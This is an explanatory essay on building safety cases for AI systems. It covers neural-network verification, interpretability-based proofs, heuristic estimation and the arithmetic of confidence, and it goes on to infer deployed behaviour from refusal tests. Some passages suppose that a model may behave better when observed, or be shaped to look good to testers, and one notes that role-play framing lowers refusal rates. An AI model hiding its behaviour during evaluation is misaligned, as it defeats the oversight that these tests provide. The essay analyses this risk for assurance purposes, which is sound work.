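A neural-network verifier is a program that takes in a trained network, a region of possible inputs, and a property the output should have. It looks for an input in the region whose output lacks the property. It may prove that no such input exists, return one as a counterexample, or run out of time.

Most regions contain far too many inputs to try one by one, so verifiers calculate bounds. Suppose a network has one input x, and its output is the sum of two hidden nodes, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). A verifier could try to prove that the output stays below 1.5 whenever x is between −1 and 1.

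1. Each hidden node has a value between 0 and 1, so the output is between 0 and 2. This is correct but does not settle the question, because it allows for both nodes reaching 1 at once, which cannot happen.
2. The verifier splits the region at x = 0. If x is between 0 and 1, the second node is always 0, so the output is at most 1.
3. If x is between −1 and 0, the first node is always 0, and the output is again at most 1.

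Because the two halves make up the whole region, a property proved on each half holds throughout the region. This argument is deductive, and it covers inputs that nobody has tried. It is hard to carry out on large networks because each ReLU node can be on or off. A network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, and a good verifier has to rule out most of these without examining them.

### The collision-avoidance networks

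*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) applied such a method to ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Its developers had stored the advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, a lot for certified aircraft hardware. As a possible replacement, they trained 45 small networks totalling less than three megabytes. Each network receives five numbers describing the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft, and scores five options: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Engineers had tested earlier versions in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but tests could not rule out bad advice between the tested points.

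Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. One is that, under specified conditions, the advice is never "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead. They proved this for all 42 networks it applies to. Another property limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. They proved it for 41 of 45 networks, which took about four and a half days of computing, and ran out of time on the other four. They also found an input for which one network's advice was inconsistent with the original table, and the developers planned to retrain that network.

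One failure occurred instead because the property being checked was stricter than safety required, although the verifier worked correctly. The researchers had specified that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring option when the other aircraft is far away and slow, and 35 networks violated this. The networks turned out to be strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, and the researchers accepted the behaviour.

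None of these proofs shows that an aircraft following the advice will avoid a collision. Katz and colleagues suggest combining their method with another to establish that. They also acknowledge that their program rounds numbers as it calculates, so its results are not strictly guaranteed.

### What verifiers handled in 2025 and 2026

Researchers compare their verifiers in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 tools and 30 sets, which still include the ACAS Xu problems, now with a time limit of about two minutes each. The table gives a selection from 2026.

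| Network's task | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Advising aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | The advice suits the other aircraft's position |
| Certifying that a controller is safe | 1,000–4,000 | From a safe state, the system stays safe |
| Setting power generators | 4,000–680,000 | No physical limit is exceeded by more than a tolerance |
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | Rewording does not change the class |
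| Classifying images with a small transformer | 68,000–76,000 | The label survives a tiny change to every pixel |
| Classifying images with VGG-16 | 138 million | The label survives changes to chosen pixels |

The winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The number of parameters is a poor guide to a problem's difficulty. Some of the VGG-16 problems allow only a single pixel to change, whereas the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, is hard to verify even at a small fraction of VGG-16's size. Its designers cut down its layers to make the problem manageable.

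Most of the image proofs cover only small changes to a single image. Ladner and colleagues report experiments in which a network trained to be easy to verify labelled 83.5% of 10,000 test images correctly. For 66% of the test images, a verifier proved that the label stays correct under any change that alters no pixel by more than 2/255 of its range. With a limit of 8/255, a similar network labelled 57% correctly and had proofs for 35%. Each proof is deductive, but the expectation that about 66% of new images will be equally secure is a generalisation from a sample.

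Verifiers do not yet scale to whole language models. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked on GPT-2 and other small models one layer at a time. Researchers use simpler stand-in networks to read a model's internal activity, and Ladner and Althoff proved limits on how far a stand-in can depart from the real layer when the input is reworded. Even after they retrained a stand-in for this purpose, only two or three of its 20 most active features could be proved to stay among the most active. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports proofs that run through at most four successive layers, in an artificial test model.

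The tools also make mistakes. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 gave at least one wrong result or left out a required counterexample. The winner made one such error and an unfinished newcomer made 955. The runner-up, which its developers wrote in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, made none. The organisers want every tool to eventually output a proof that a separate program can check. Until then, anyone who cites a verifier in a safety case has to answer Yuan and Kelly's critical question about whether the analysts did the proof correctly.

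### Using an understanding of the model to shorten a proof

A proof about a single image's neighbourhood gives little information about a model's overall performance. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) looked for proofs about accuracy on all possible inputs. They trained 151 tiny transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, so a computer can find a model's exact accuracy by running it on every one. But each additional number in the input would multiply the work by at least 64.

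The researchers then used mechanistic interpretability, which means working out from a network's weights what algorithm it has learned. They found that the models give larger numbers more attention, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copy the number that gets the most. They used this to prove that if such a model is right on certain simple sequences, containing at most three different numbers, it is also right on the more varied sequences related to them. They therefore had to check only the simple ones. They also replaced some calculations with worst-case bounds that took less computation.

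| Proof | Arithmetic operations (approx.) | Accuracy proved (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check the simple sequences | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Add cheap worst-case bounds | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Use a cruder bound for one component | 2²¹ | 0.0003% |

All four rows describe the same models, whose true accuracy is 99.92%. The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and its bound is less than five percentage points lower. Further small reductions in length lower the bound a great deal. Among proofs of similar length, the bound was tighter when the proof was based on a more accurate description of the model.

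The bounds become loose because an explanation of a network is never complete and leaves small errors that look like random noise. In practice these errors largely cancel out, but a valid proof has to assume that they combine in the worst possible way unless it can show otherwise. In one attempt, this assumption produced an error estimate many times larger than the real error, which made the bound useless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the errors don't build up, which would be a serious obstacle for larger models with many layers.

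Later work has extended the method to other small models. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) formally proves how one type of layer works in networks that do clock arithmetic. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) covers 100 networks that learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. The proof guaranteed almost 100% accuracy for about half of them. For the rest, the guaranteed minimum was 0%, so the proof established nothing about their accuracy. Many of these networks did not fit the explanation the proof relied on, so the failed proofs exposed a gap in the researchers' understanding.

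People had to write each of these proofs by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes a way to generate them automatically from a crosscoder, a tool that breaks down a model's activity across several layers into simpler features. In a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, the method gave informative bounds for single layers but not for the whole model.

### Guaranteed safe AI

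All of these proofs cover only the network's output. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes extending them to the output's consequences, using three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in the world model. The guarantee may be an upper bound on the probability of failure.

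For ACAS Xu, the world model would describe how aircraft move and respond to advice, and the specification would set a minimum distance between them. A proof could then show that following the advice prevents collisions, which Katz and colleagues left open.

The main objection is that such a proof concerns only the aircraft in the world model. Applying it to real aircraft requires the premise that the model allows for everything they might do, and only observation can support that premise. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes the approach in its research agenda but notes that reliable world models are still hard to build. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of 163 works on AI systems that plan with learned world models, concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not make such systems safe, because errors can also enter through observations,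 memory or the evaluation of plans.

Proponents reply that a world model only has to cover the effects that matter to the specification, and need not be complete or exact. Where possible, it should allow for more than can really happen. If nobody knows how sharply the other aircraft will turn, the model can include every physically possible turn, so that a proof covering all of them also covers the turn the aircraft actually makes.

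This works well for quantities that the modellers know to be uncertain, but it does not help with something they left out, such as a frozen sensor or an operator who ignores the advice. They cannot allow for everything, because no advice can rule out a collision if the other aircraft may do anything. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) suggests a further reply, that an AI system could learn a world model with a measurable error and correct it when events depart from it. That would help people notice when the premise had failed. But the measurements would come from situations the system had already met, so trusting them in new ones would still be a defeasible step.

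The proposal therefore turns the doubt about consequences into a stated premise, as deductivists recommend, and engineers can test a world model separately from the AI system. This achieves more in some subjects than in others, because physics supports a good model of how aircraft move, but there is no comparable theory of what people will do after talking to a chatbot. The Singapore document also describes a more limited approach, in which an AI system turns part of what it has learned into ordinary program code that engineers can verify. It compares this to a physicist who could program a rocket's steering but not her own ability to recognise her mother.

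### Presuming independence

Gross and colleagues suggest that one could avoid the worst-case assumption by accepting a well-founded estimate instead of a guarantee. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their project, has worked on such estimates for several years. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts from the principle that two quantities should be treated as independent until someone gives a reason to think otherwise.

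For example, suppose we want to estimate the share of whole numbers divisible by both 4 and 6. A quarter are divisible by 4 and a sixth by 6, so presuming independence gives 1/4 × 1/6 = 1/24, or about 4.2%. But every multiple of 6 is even, which raises its chance of being divisible by 4 from a quarter to a half. Taking this into account changes the estimate to 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/12 (about 8.3%), which is the correct share.

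The first estimate was defeasible, and the remark about even numbers undercut it. ARC wants an algorithm, called a heuristic estimator, that takes a quantity and a set of such arguments and calculates the best current estimate. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether any algorithm can accept all the good arguments without also accepting spurious ones. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors, because if it could predict that an estimate was probably too low, it should already have raised that estimate.

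These estimates differ from sampling in how they treat unchecked cases. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* considers the share of numbers below 2³⁰ that have an even number of prime factors. If three of eight randomly drawn numbers have this property, sampling gives an estimate of 37.5%. ARC's method starts at 50% and treats each result as information about that number only, so its estimate falls by about a ten-millionth of a percentage point.

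ARC applies this rule because training may have shaped a model to look good to the people testing it. Under the rule, a developer could not infer from 3,000 refused requests that the model would refuse the next one, and would have to work out its likely behaviour from the weights. ARC allows sampling to learn what users ask for, since nothing has optimised their requests to mislead anyone.

The latest result is for networks with random weights, as they are before training. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate a network's average output without running it on any input. They calculate how each layer changes the mean and spread of the inputs, adding finer statistics where they need more accuracy. They prove that for sufficiently wide networks of fixed depth, under some technical conditions, this method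 takes less computation than sampling for the same average error. In experiments on networks with four hidden layers of 256 nodes, the method sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the computation.

The new method also did well on rare events, which matter most for safety. Running a network on N inputs reveals almost nothing about events much rarer than one in N. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the method sometimes estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1/N to within 30%, using about as much computation as those N runs.

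The method does not yet work for trained networks, where training has created many correlations that a presumption of independence would miss. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to detect them by watching the weights change during training. ARC says that even matching sampling on a 432-parameter model from *AlgZoo*, its collection of very small trained models, would be a major breakthrough. An estimate of this kind also comes without a guarantee, so a correlation that nobody has noticed could make it badly wrong.

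### From the theorem to the system in use

A verifier proves statements of the form "for every input in region R, network N gives an output with property P". A safety case that relies on such a proof must also justify the choice of N, R and P.

The network is usually the easiest part to defend. Engineers can check that the weights in the released product are the ones they verified. Because of rounding, a proof about exact numbers may still fail in a borderline case on a real computer, and Ladner and colleagues concede that the competition's rules for judging counterexamples cannot fully solve this. ACAS Xu also has to choose among its 45 networks, according to its previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and a proof about one network does not show that the system will choose the right one.

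The region is harder to defend. A region defined by small changes to each pixel does not include fog or a new photograph of the same road sign. For the sentence classifiers in the 2026 competition, researchers generated rewordings of a sentence, used a language model to convert each into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box around the results. A proof covers every point in the box, but it does not cover the language model's conversion, and a rewording that nobody generated may fall outside the box. Even a well-chosen region may not match what users send after release.

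For ACAS Xu, engineers could write the property as an inequality between scores, and they still specified the wrong property in one case. Nobody has a formula for "does not help with a serious crime". A developer could train a second model to recognise harmful replies and try to prove that it always gives the first model's replies a low score. The developer would still have to compare the scores with people's judgements on a sample of replies to find out whether a low score means that a reply is harmless.

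## How doubt about premises passes to the conclusion

A valid argument with true premises has a true conclusion. But the premises of a safety case are seldom certain, and even when each premise is very probable, the conclusion can fail to be. Suppose an AI agent has ten safeguards, and its safety case includes a separate premise that each one works. It follows that all ten work. But if each premise has a 98% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true may be much lower.

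The philosopher Ernest Adams proved a limit on this loss. If the improbability of a statement is the probability that it is false, the improbability of a valid argument's conclusion is at most the sum of the improbabilities of its premises:

1 − P(c) ≤ [1 − P(p₁)] + [1 − P(p₂)] + … + [1 − P(pₙ)]

The proof takes three steps:

1. Because the argument is valid, the conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false.
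2. So the conclusion is no more likely to be false than "at least one premise is false" is to be true.
3. That probability is at most the sum of the separate improbabilities, because the sum counts situations in which several premises are false more than once.

If a valid argument has ten premises, each with a probability of 0.98, their probabilities of being false add up to 0.20, so the conclusion has a probability of at least 0.80. If the premises are independent, the probability that all ten are true is 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82. With fifty such premises, the probabilities of being false add up to 1, so the lower bound on the conclusion's probability falls to 0. If the fifty premises are independent, the probability that all of them are true is about 0.36.

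The worst case arises when no two premises are ever false together. Each of the fifty would then be false in a different 2% of possible situations, so exactly one would always be false. If instead they all depend on a single fact and are false together, the probability that all are true is still 0.98. The bound is only a minimum, since a conclusion can be true for some other reason when a premise is false.

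The conclusion of a valid argument with one premise is at least as probable as the premise, but evidence that supports the premise may not support the conclusion. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, give the example of a card drawn from a pack. Learning that the card is an ace raises the probability that it is the ace of hearts from 1/52 to 1/4. If the card is the ace of hearts, it must be red, but the probability that it is red stays at 1/2. A safety case author who has evidence for a compound claim therefore has to check that the evidence supports each part.

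Defeasible steps lose probability in much the same way as deductive ones. If a premise has probability 0.95, and the conclusion has probability 0.9 given that premise, the conclusion has a probability of at least 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. A deductivist who turns the doubt about the step into a premise with probability 0.9 gets nearly the same minimum, 0.85, from Adams's bound. Some defeasible logics do not add up doubts. In Pollock's, a conclusion is rated as highly as its weakest premise, so a conclusion drawn from fifty premises rated 0.98 would also be rated 0.98, which is correct only if the premises are all false in the same cases.

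### The lottery and preface paradoxes

In deductivism, as Rushby describes it, engineers accept a claim once the evidence for it passes a threshold, and then accept whatever follows validly from their accepted claims. Two paradoxes from the 1960s show that these two rules conflict.

In Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox, a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner. The statement "ticket 1 will lose" has a probability of 0.999, so anyone with an acceptance threshold of 0.99 should accept it. The same is true for every other ticket. Together these statements imply that no ticket will win, which contradicts the fact that one will. The thousand improbabilities of 0.001 add up to 1, so Adams's bound allows the conclusion to have a probability of zero, which is its actual probability in this case.

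In David Makinson's preface paradox, an author has checked every statement in a book and believes each of them. Because long books almost always contain mistakes, the author also believes, and writes in the preface, that at least one statement is false. Each belief seems reasonable, but they cannot all be true. Someone who writes a safety case with hundreds of claims is in the same position, and has more reason to expect a mistake after reading Greenwell, Holloway and Knight's finding that industrial safety cases often contain fallacies.

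Philosophers have responded by giving up or restricting one of the rules:

- Kyburg kept the threshold and denied that people should accept everything their accepted beliefs jointly imply. A reviewer who follows him can accept every premise of a valid safety case and still reject its top claim.
- Pollock held that the lottery statements defeat one another. The argument that ticket 1 will lose is no better than the arguments for the other 999, and they cannot all be right, so none of them stands. This is less attractive for the preface, because an author who withdrew every statement would have no book.
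- Richard Jeffrey proposed doing without acceptance and reasoning only with probabilities. This removes the conflict, but a safety case would then contain no settled claims on which to build further steps, which is what Rushby wants to preserve.
- Hannes Leitgeb keeps both rules but makes the threshold depend on the question. Someone who asks only whether ticket 7 will win may accept that it will lose, while someone who asks which ticket will win may not.

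Engineers can reduce the conflict by setting the threshold according to the number of premises. To guarantee a probability of at least 95% for a conclusion that rests on fifty equally doubtful premises, each premise needs a probability of 99.9%. That level is practical for a premise that can be confirmed by checking a document against a list, but much harder to reach for a claim about what a language model's users will do.

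### The sum of doubts

Bloomfield and Rushby built Adams's bound into Assurance 2.0 as the "sum of doubts" rule. The doubt in a claim is one minus the confidence in it, and the doubt in a parent claim is at most the total doubt in its subclaims and side claim. If an analyst applies the rule at every step, the doubt in the top claim is at most the sum of the doubts at the bottom of the argument. They also offered a less cautious alternative, the product rule, which multiplies the confidences.

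Barrett and colleagues tried both rules on part of the cyberattack safety case. The main claim was that a developer can detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its system offline within seven days. It rested on three subclaims and four side claims. With illustrative probabilities, the sum of doubts gave a confidence of zero and the product gave about 0.2. For the main claim to reach 95%, each of the seven supporting claims would need about 99.3% under either rule, which they considered extremely difficult. They list independence among the assumptions of both rules, but the sum of doubts does not require it.

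Under both rules, oddly, deleting part of an argument raises the result. In the example of the ten safeguards, removing five premises raises the guaranteed confidence from 80% to 90%. A developer could therefore improve the number by leaving out the premises that are hardest to show.

This is one reason Bloomfield and Rushby require reviewers to check soundness before anyone assigns a probability. The reviewers must agree that the subclaims and side claim of every step imply the step's parent claim, and that the evidence for each of the lowest claims is strong enough. The argument with five missing premises fails this check, because five working safeguards do not imply that all ten work. Only a case that passes gets a probability, which helps engineers compare versions of the case, for example when they want a cheaper one for a less critical system. Bloomfield and Rushby attach little significance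 to the absolute values.

The order matters because a probability calculation uses only the claims that are present and does not detect a missing one. But the soundness check is still subject to the lottery paradox. Reviewers accept premises one at a time, so a case can pass with many small doubts that add up to a large one. The probability calculation afterwards can reveal the combined doubt.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, no longer recommend either rule for general use, because the results are nearly always very low and hardly depend on how the argument works. In their new method, the formula depends on how the subclaims support the parent. The table compares the old and new formulas for three subclaims with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8.

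| How the subclaims support the parent | Calculation | Confidence in the parent |
|---|---|---|
| All are needed, and their dependence is unknown | Subtract the sum of the doubts from 1 | 0.55 |
| All are needed, and they are independent | Multiply the confidences | 0.61 |
| All are needed, and each builds on the one before | Multiply, using 0.89 and 0.95 as the later confidences given the earlier claims | 0.76 |
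| Each covers a separate and equal share of the risk | Take the average | 0.85 |
| They overlap completely | Take the highest | 0.90 |
| They give independent support to the same claim | Multiply the doubts and subtract from 1 | 0.997 |

The seven-day claim belongs in the third row. The developer has to detect the attack, then revise the safety case, then shut the system down, and each subclaim assumes that the previous stage succeeded. Multiplying the confidences therefore gives the exact confidence in the whole claim, without assuming independence.

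The average is easier to misuse. It suits a claim about whichever hazard arises. If three hazards are equally likely and the system handles them with probabilities of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8, it has a 0.85 chance of handling the one that occurs. But the claim that the system can handle all three hazards requires every subclaim to be true, and its probability may be as low as 0.55.

In the last row, adding subclaims can raise confidence instead of lowering it. Suppose testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and an automatic analysis of the code gives 90%. If their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 0.05 × 0.10, which leaves 99.5% confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply this by their confidence in the side claim that the two methods are independent and sufficient. If that confidence is 90%, the result is about 89.5%, which is lower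 than the confidence from testing alone. The formula assigns zero confidence to the case where the side claim is false, although the test results would still be worth something.

### Lines of evidence that share an assumption

Developers often present several lines of evidence for the same claim, hoping that they will not all be wrong. How much this helps depends on what the lines have in common. The following figures are illustrative.

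Suppose a developer uses refusal tests, attacks by outside experts, an automated audit and a trial with a few customers to show that a model will not help with serious crimes. All four rely on the assumption that the model behaves no better when it is observed, which has a probability of 0.9. If the assumption is true, each line of evidence holds with probability 0.95, independently of the others. If it is false, each holds with probability 0.5.

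Taken singly, each line has a probability of 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.905 of holding, and so 0.095 of failing. An analyst who treated the four as independent would put the chance that all fail at 0.095⁴, or about 0.00008. The correct calculation considers the assumption first:

- If it is true, all four fail with probability 0.05⁴, or 0.00000625.
- If it is false, all four fail with probability 0.5⁴, or 0.0625.
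- Overall, the probability is 0.9 × 0.00000625 + 0.1 × 0.0625, or about 0.0063.

This is nearly 80 times the figure for independent lines, and almost all of it comes from cases where the assumption is false. A fifth line of the same kind would only halve it. Raising the probability of the assumption from 0.9 to 0.99 would cut it to a tenth. The developer would therefore do better to study whether the model recognises observation than to run another test that depends on the answer. The same reasoning is relevant to the separate lines of evidence in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report.

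Shared dependence makes premises more likely to fail together, which weakens an argument that uses them as backups for each other but helps one that needs them all. If the argument needed all four lines to hold, the probability that they did would be about 0.74, compared with 0.67 if they were independent and a minimum of 0.62 under Adams's bound.

Where the dependence is more complicated, analysts can draw a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which quantities influence which others. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example in which engineers use the same specification to write a program and to derive its oracle, the procedure that decides whether each test result is right. An error in the specification can make the program produce wrong results and the oracle accept them as right. The ordinary diagram of a safety case shows the program and the oracle on separate branches, with no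 arrow for their common origin. Software cannot add that arrow automatically, so someone who understands the system has to identify the dependence.

### From confidence in a claim to the chance of failure

The top claim of a safety case may itself contain a probability, such as "the system fails on at most one request in 10,000". No method of estimating that rate from tests gives a developer 100% confidence in the claim, so an analyst has to combine the rate with the confidence to find the chance of a failure.

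Let y be the highest failure rate that the claim allows, and let 1 − x be the confidence in the claim.

1. With probability 1 − x, the claim is true, and a random request leads to a failure with probability at most y.
2. With probability x, the claim is false. Nothing is known about the failure rate in that case, so it could be as high as 1.
3. The overall chance of a failure on a random request is therefore at most (1 − x)y + x, which equals x + y − xy.

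Suppose the target is a failure chance of 0.001 and the developer claims a rate of y = 0.0001. The bound meets the target only if x is at most 0.0009/0.9999, so the developer needs about 99.91% confidence in the claim. With 99% confidence, the bound is about 0.0101, which is ten times the target. Claiming a lower rate hardly reduces the confidence needed, since even a claim that the system never fails would require 99.9%.

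The bound is conservative because it assumes that the system always fails if the main claim is false. An author who finds this unreasonable can argue for a better worst case. If separate evidence shows that a backup safeguard would keep the failure rate below 0.1 even if the main claim were false, the required confidence falls to about 99.1%. However, the backup has to work in the situations where the main claim is wrong, and it may not if it relies on the same assumptions.

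Diemert and Weber (2025), in *Certus*, warn that non-experts may hear "0.93 confidence" and conclude that the system has a 0.07 chance of failing. This is a misreading, because the 0.07 is doubt about whether the claim is true, not the chance of failure in any particular use. But if nothing is known about how the system behaves when the claim is false, the chance of failure could be that high, so a decision-maker who sees only the confidence number would be wrong to dismiss the 0.07 figure altogether.

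### Criticism of confidence numbers

Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve published methods for calculating confidence. Five used Bayesian networks, one used weighted averages, and six used Dempster–Shafer theory or a related approach, which lets an analyst leave part of a judgement uncommitted. The inventors usually supported their method with an example in which it gave a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway repeated these examples where they could, then changed some of the inputs to look for answers that made no sense. They stayed close to the original examples so that the results could not easily be blamed on misuse of the method. Nine of the twelve methods gave answers that made no sense.

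Bloomfield and Rushby describe several of the failures:

- A parent claim had about twenty subclaims, of which one had very low confidence and the rest had high confidence. The parent still came out high, so the calculation hid the one serious weakness.
- Two subclaims with confidences of 95% and 50% had an average of 72.5%. Splitting the stronger one into ten subclaims, each at 95%, raised the average to 90.9% without any new evidence.
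- A safety claim depended on having a complete list of hazards. When confidence in the list fell from 99.9% to 0.01%, confidence in safety fell only from about 90% to 86%.
- One method behaved like the product rule, so a single slightly weaker subclaim, or simply a larger number of subclaims, lowered the result sharply.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their procedure avoids these results. Under it, reviewers would reject the very doubtful subclaim and the incomplete hazard list as unsound before any calculation. If confidence in the list were 85%, their formula would multiply by 0.85, so the doubt would have its full effect. If a subclaim were split into ten, they think each smaller piece of evidence would deserve less confidence than the whole.

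The reply works for extreme cases but is weaker for a subclaim that reviewers accept with some hesitation. If nineteen subclaims have 99% confidence and one has 70%, the average is about 97.6%, which gives little sign of the weak subclaim. The defence against splitting also relies on assessors lowering their estimates by the right amount, and Bloomfield and Rushby offer no experiment to show that they do.

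Graydon and Holloway put the burden of proof on those who propose a method, who need more than one good example to show that it is reliable. A single bad example shows that people cannot always trust it. Graydon and Holloway ask for controlled experiments or historical studies before anyone uses a method's numbers in deciding whether to put a critical system into service. Only two of the twelve methods had been through any empirical assessment.

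Verbal and numerical estimates can both mislead. Bloomfield and Rushby note that officials understood the phrase "fair chance" of success in different ways before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961. They also cite the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, whose managers trusted numerical risk estimates while engineers had serious concerns about how its seals behaved in the cold.

Diemert and Weber try to combine the two approaches. They find that existing methods make users express vague judgements as precise numbers, and that nobody can say why 0.93 should be acceptable and 0.92 not. Their language, Certus, lets an assessor describe confidence with terms such as "low" or "high". Each term covers a range of values without sharp boundaries, and the assessor writes out the rules for combining them. This makes the judgements easier to read, but it doesn't show which rule is right. The one ready-made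 rule in Certus takes an average, so nineteen subclaims rated "certain" and one rated "zero" would still produce "very high".

### Separating disbelief from ignorance

A single probability also hides how much evidence lies behind it. Someone who has seen a safeguard work in 50 of 100 trials and someone who has never seen it tried might both say 0.5. Subjective logic keeps these cases apart by dividing an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. Herd, Zacchi and Burton (2024), in *A deductive approach to safety assurance*, apply it to safety arguments. For r favourable observations and s unfavourable ones, they calculate:

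- belief = r/(r + s + 2)
- disbelief = s/(r + s + 2)
- uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2)

After 50 successes and 50 failures, belief and disbelief are both about 0.49 and uncertainty is about 0.02. With no trials, uncertainty is 1. An opinion also includes a base rate, the probability to assume when there is no evidence.

Herd and colleagues treat a safety case as a contract in which the system meets certain guarantees if certain assumptions hold. Their example is a network that recognises traffic signs for a car's motorway autopilot and must not miss a sign for roadworks. They assume that the camera works properly and that the weather is within specified limits. In a test under those conditions, the network found 98% of the signs. They add what they call the resilience claim, that the car will detect when an assumption fails and switch the autopilot off.

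The method combines three opinions: whether the assumptions hold, whether the system is safe if they do, and whether it is safe if they do not. For plain probabilities, the calculation is:

P(safe) = P(assumptions hold) × P(safe if they hold) + P(assumptions fail) × P(safe if they fail)

The example of the four lines of evidence and the conservative bound both used the same formula, but the bound sets the last probability to zero. Subjective logic also carries the uncertainty through the calculation, and Herd and colleagues report a cautious figure from the lower end of the resulting range. This addresses the complaint that one number hides ignorance, and it requires authors to say what will happen if their assumptions fail.

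Dividing confidence into belief, disbelief and uncertainty does not answer all of Graydon and Holloway's criticism. They found implausible results for nine methods, one of which, by Duan and colleagues, already used this division. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that such methods are suited to weighing evidence, but that logic should govern the steps between claims.

The formulas for belief and uncertainty also assume that every observation is informative. For the model that refused 3,000 criminal requests, they give a belief of 0.9993 and an uncertainty of 0.0007, whether or not the model recognised the test. The developer has to express any doubt about evaluation awareness in a separate opinion, for which the 3,000 refusals provide no evidence.

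## From test results to behaviour in use

A developer whose model refused all 3,000 criminal requests in a test wants to know what it will do when real users send such requests. The developer must infer the model's general failure rate from the test, and then infer from that rate how the model will respond to particular requests. Both inferences are defeasible, even when the arithmetic between them is deductive.

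### From a rate to a single case

Philosophers call the inference from a rate to a particular case a statistical syllogism:

- Most Fs are G.
- This is an F.
- So, presumably, it is G.

For example, the model refuses 99.9% of criminal requests, and this is a criminal request, so presumably the model will refuse it. Pollock added a rule that a more specific class undercuts such an inference if the case belongs to that class and the rate there differs from the general rate. If the request comes at the end of a long role-play, and the model refuses only 40% of criminal requests made that way, the 99.9% figure is still true but gives no reason to expect a refusal here.

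A rate's reference class is the group it was calculated from, and every request belongs to many such classes. Pollock's rule favours the narrower class when one lies inside the other, but it doesn't settle cases where two classes only partly overlap. For example, the model might refuse 99% of requests about hacking and 40% of requests in role-plays, while nobody has measured how often it refuses requests about hacking in role-plays.

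The rule also requires some reason to think that the rates differ, so pointing out that a request belongs to a narrower class does not by itself defeat the argument. This helps developers before a release, because they have no record yet of the narrowest class that matters, which is requests from real users to this particular model.

### The rule of three

To get a rate from a test without failures, statisticians use a shortcut known as the rule of three:

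1. Let p be the probability that the model fails on a request. If the requests are independent, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ.
2. Find the failure rate at which such a run would have only a 5% chance: (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.
3. Take natural logarithms of both sides: n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.
4. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

With 3,000 trials and no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. If the true rate were any higher, the developer would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures. The probability that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000 also depends on how plausible each rate was before the test. If all rates from 0 to 1 were equally plausible beforehand, that probability is about 95%.

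The bound shrinks slowly as trials are added, so a claim of at most one failure in a million requests needs three million trials without a failure. A single failure in the original 3,000 trials would have raised the bound to about 1 in 630. If users send a million criminal requests, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 allows for a thousand failures.

The derivation is deductive, so all the doubt lies in its premises. It assumes that the test requests are independent draws from actual use, that the system stays the same, and that the testers recognise every failure.

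### How the assumptions hold up for language models

Test requests are rarely a random sample of the requests a model receives in use. A difference between the situations in a test and those in use, called distribution shift, can change the failure rate even when the model stays the same. Suppose a model fails on 1 in 10,000 ordinary requests and 1 in 20 hostile ones. It would fail on about 1 in 1,700 requests in a test where 1% are hostile, but on about 1 in 390 in use if 5% of users' requests are hostile.

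*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) measures how well OpenAI's tests predict behaviour in use. It compares the results of two kinds of test with what happened after release. One, a common kind, uses real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. The other simulates use by having a new model write the next reply in a random selection of users' earlier conversations. For the kinds of forbidden content whose frequency changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted a rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases. The difficult prompts gave the correct prediction in 7 of 13, about as many as would be expected from guessing.

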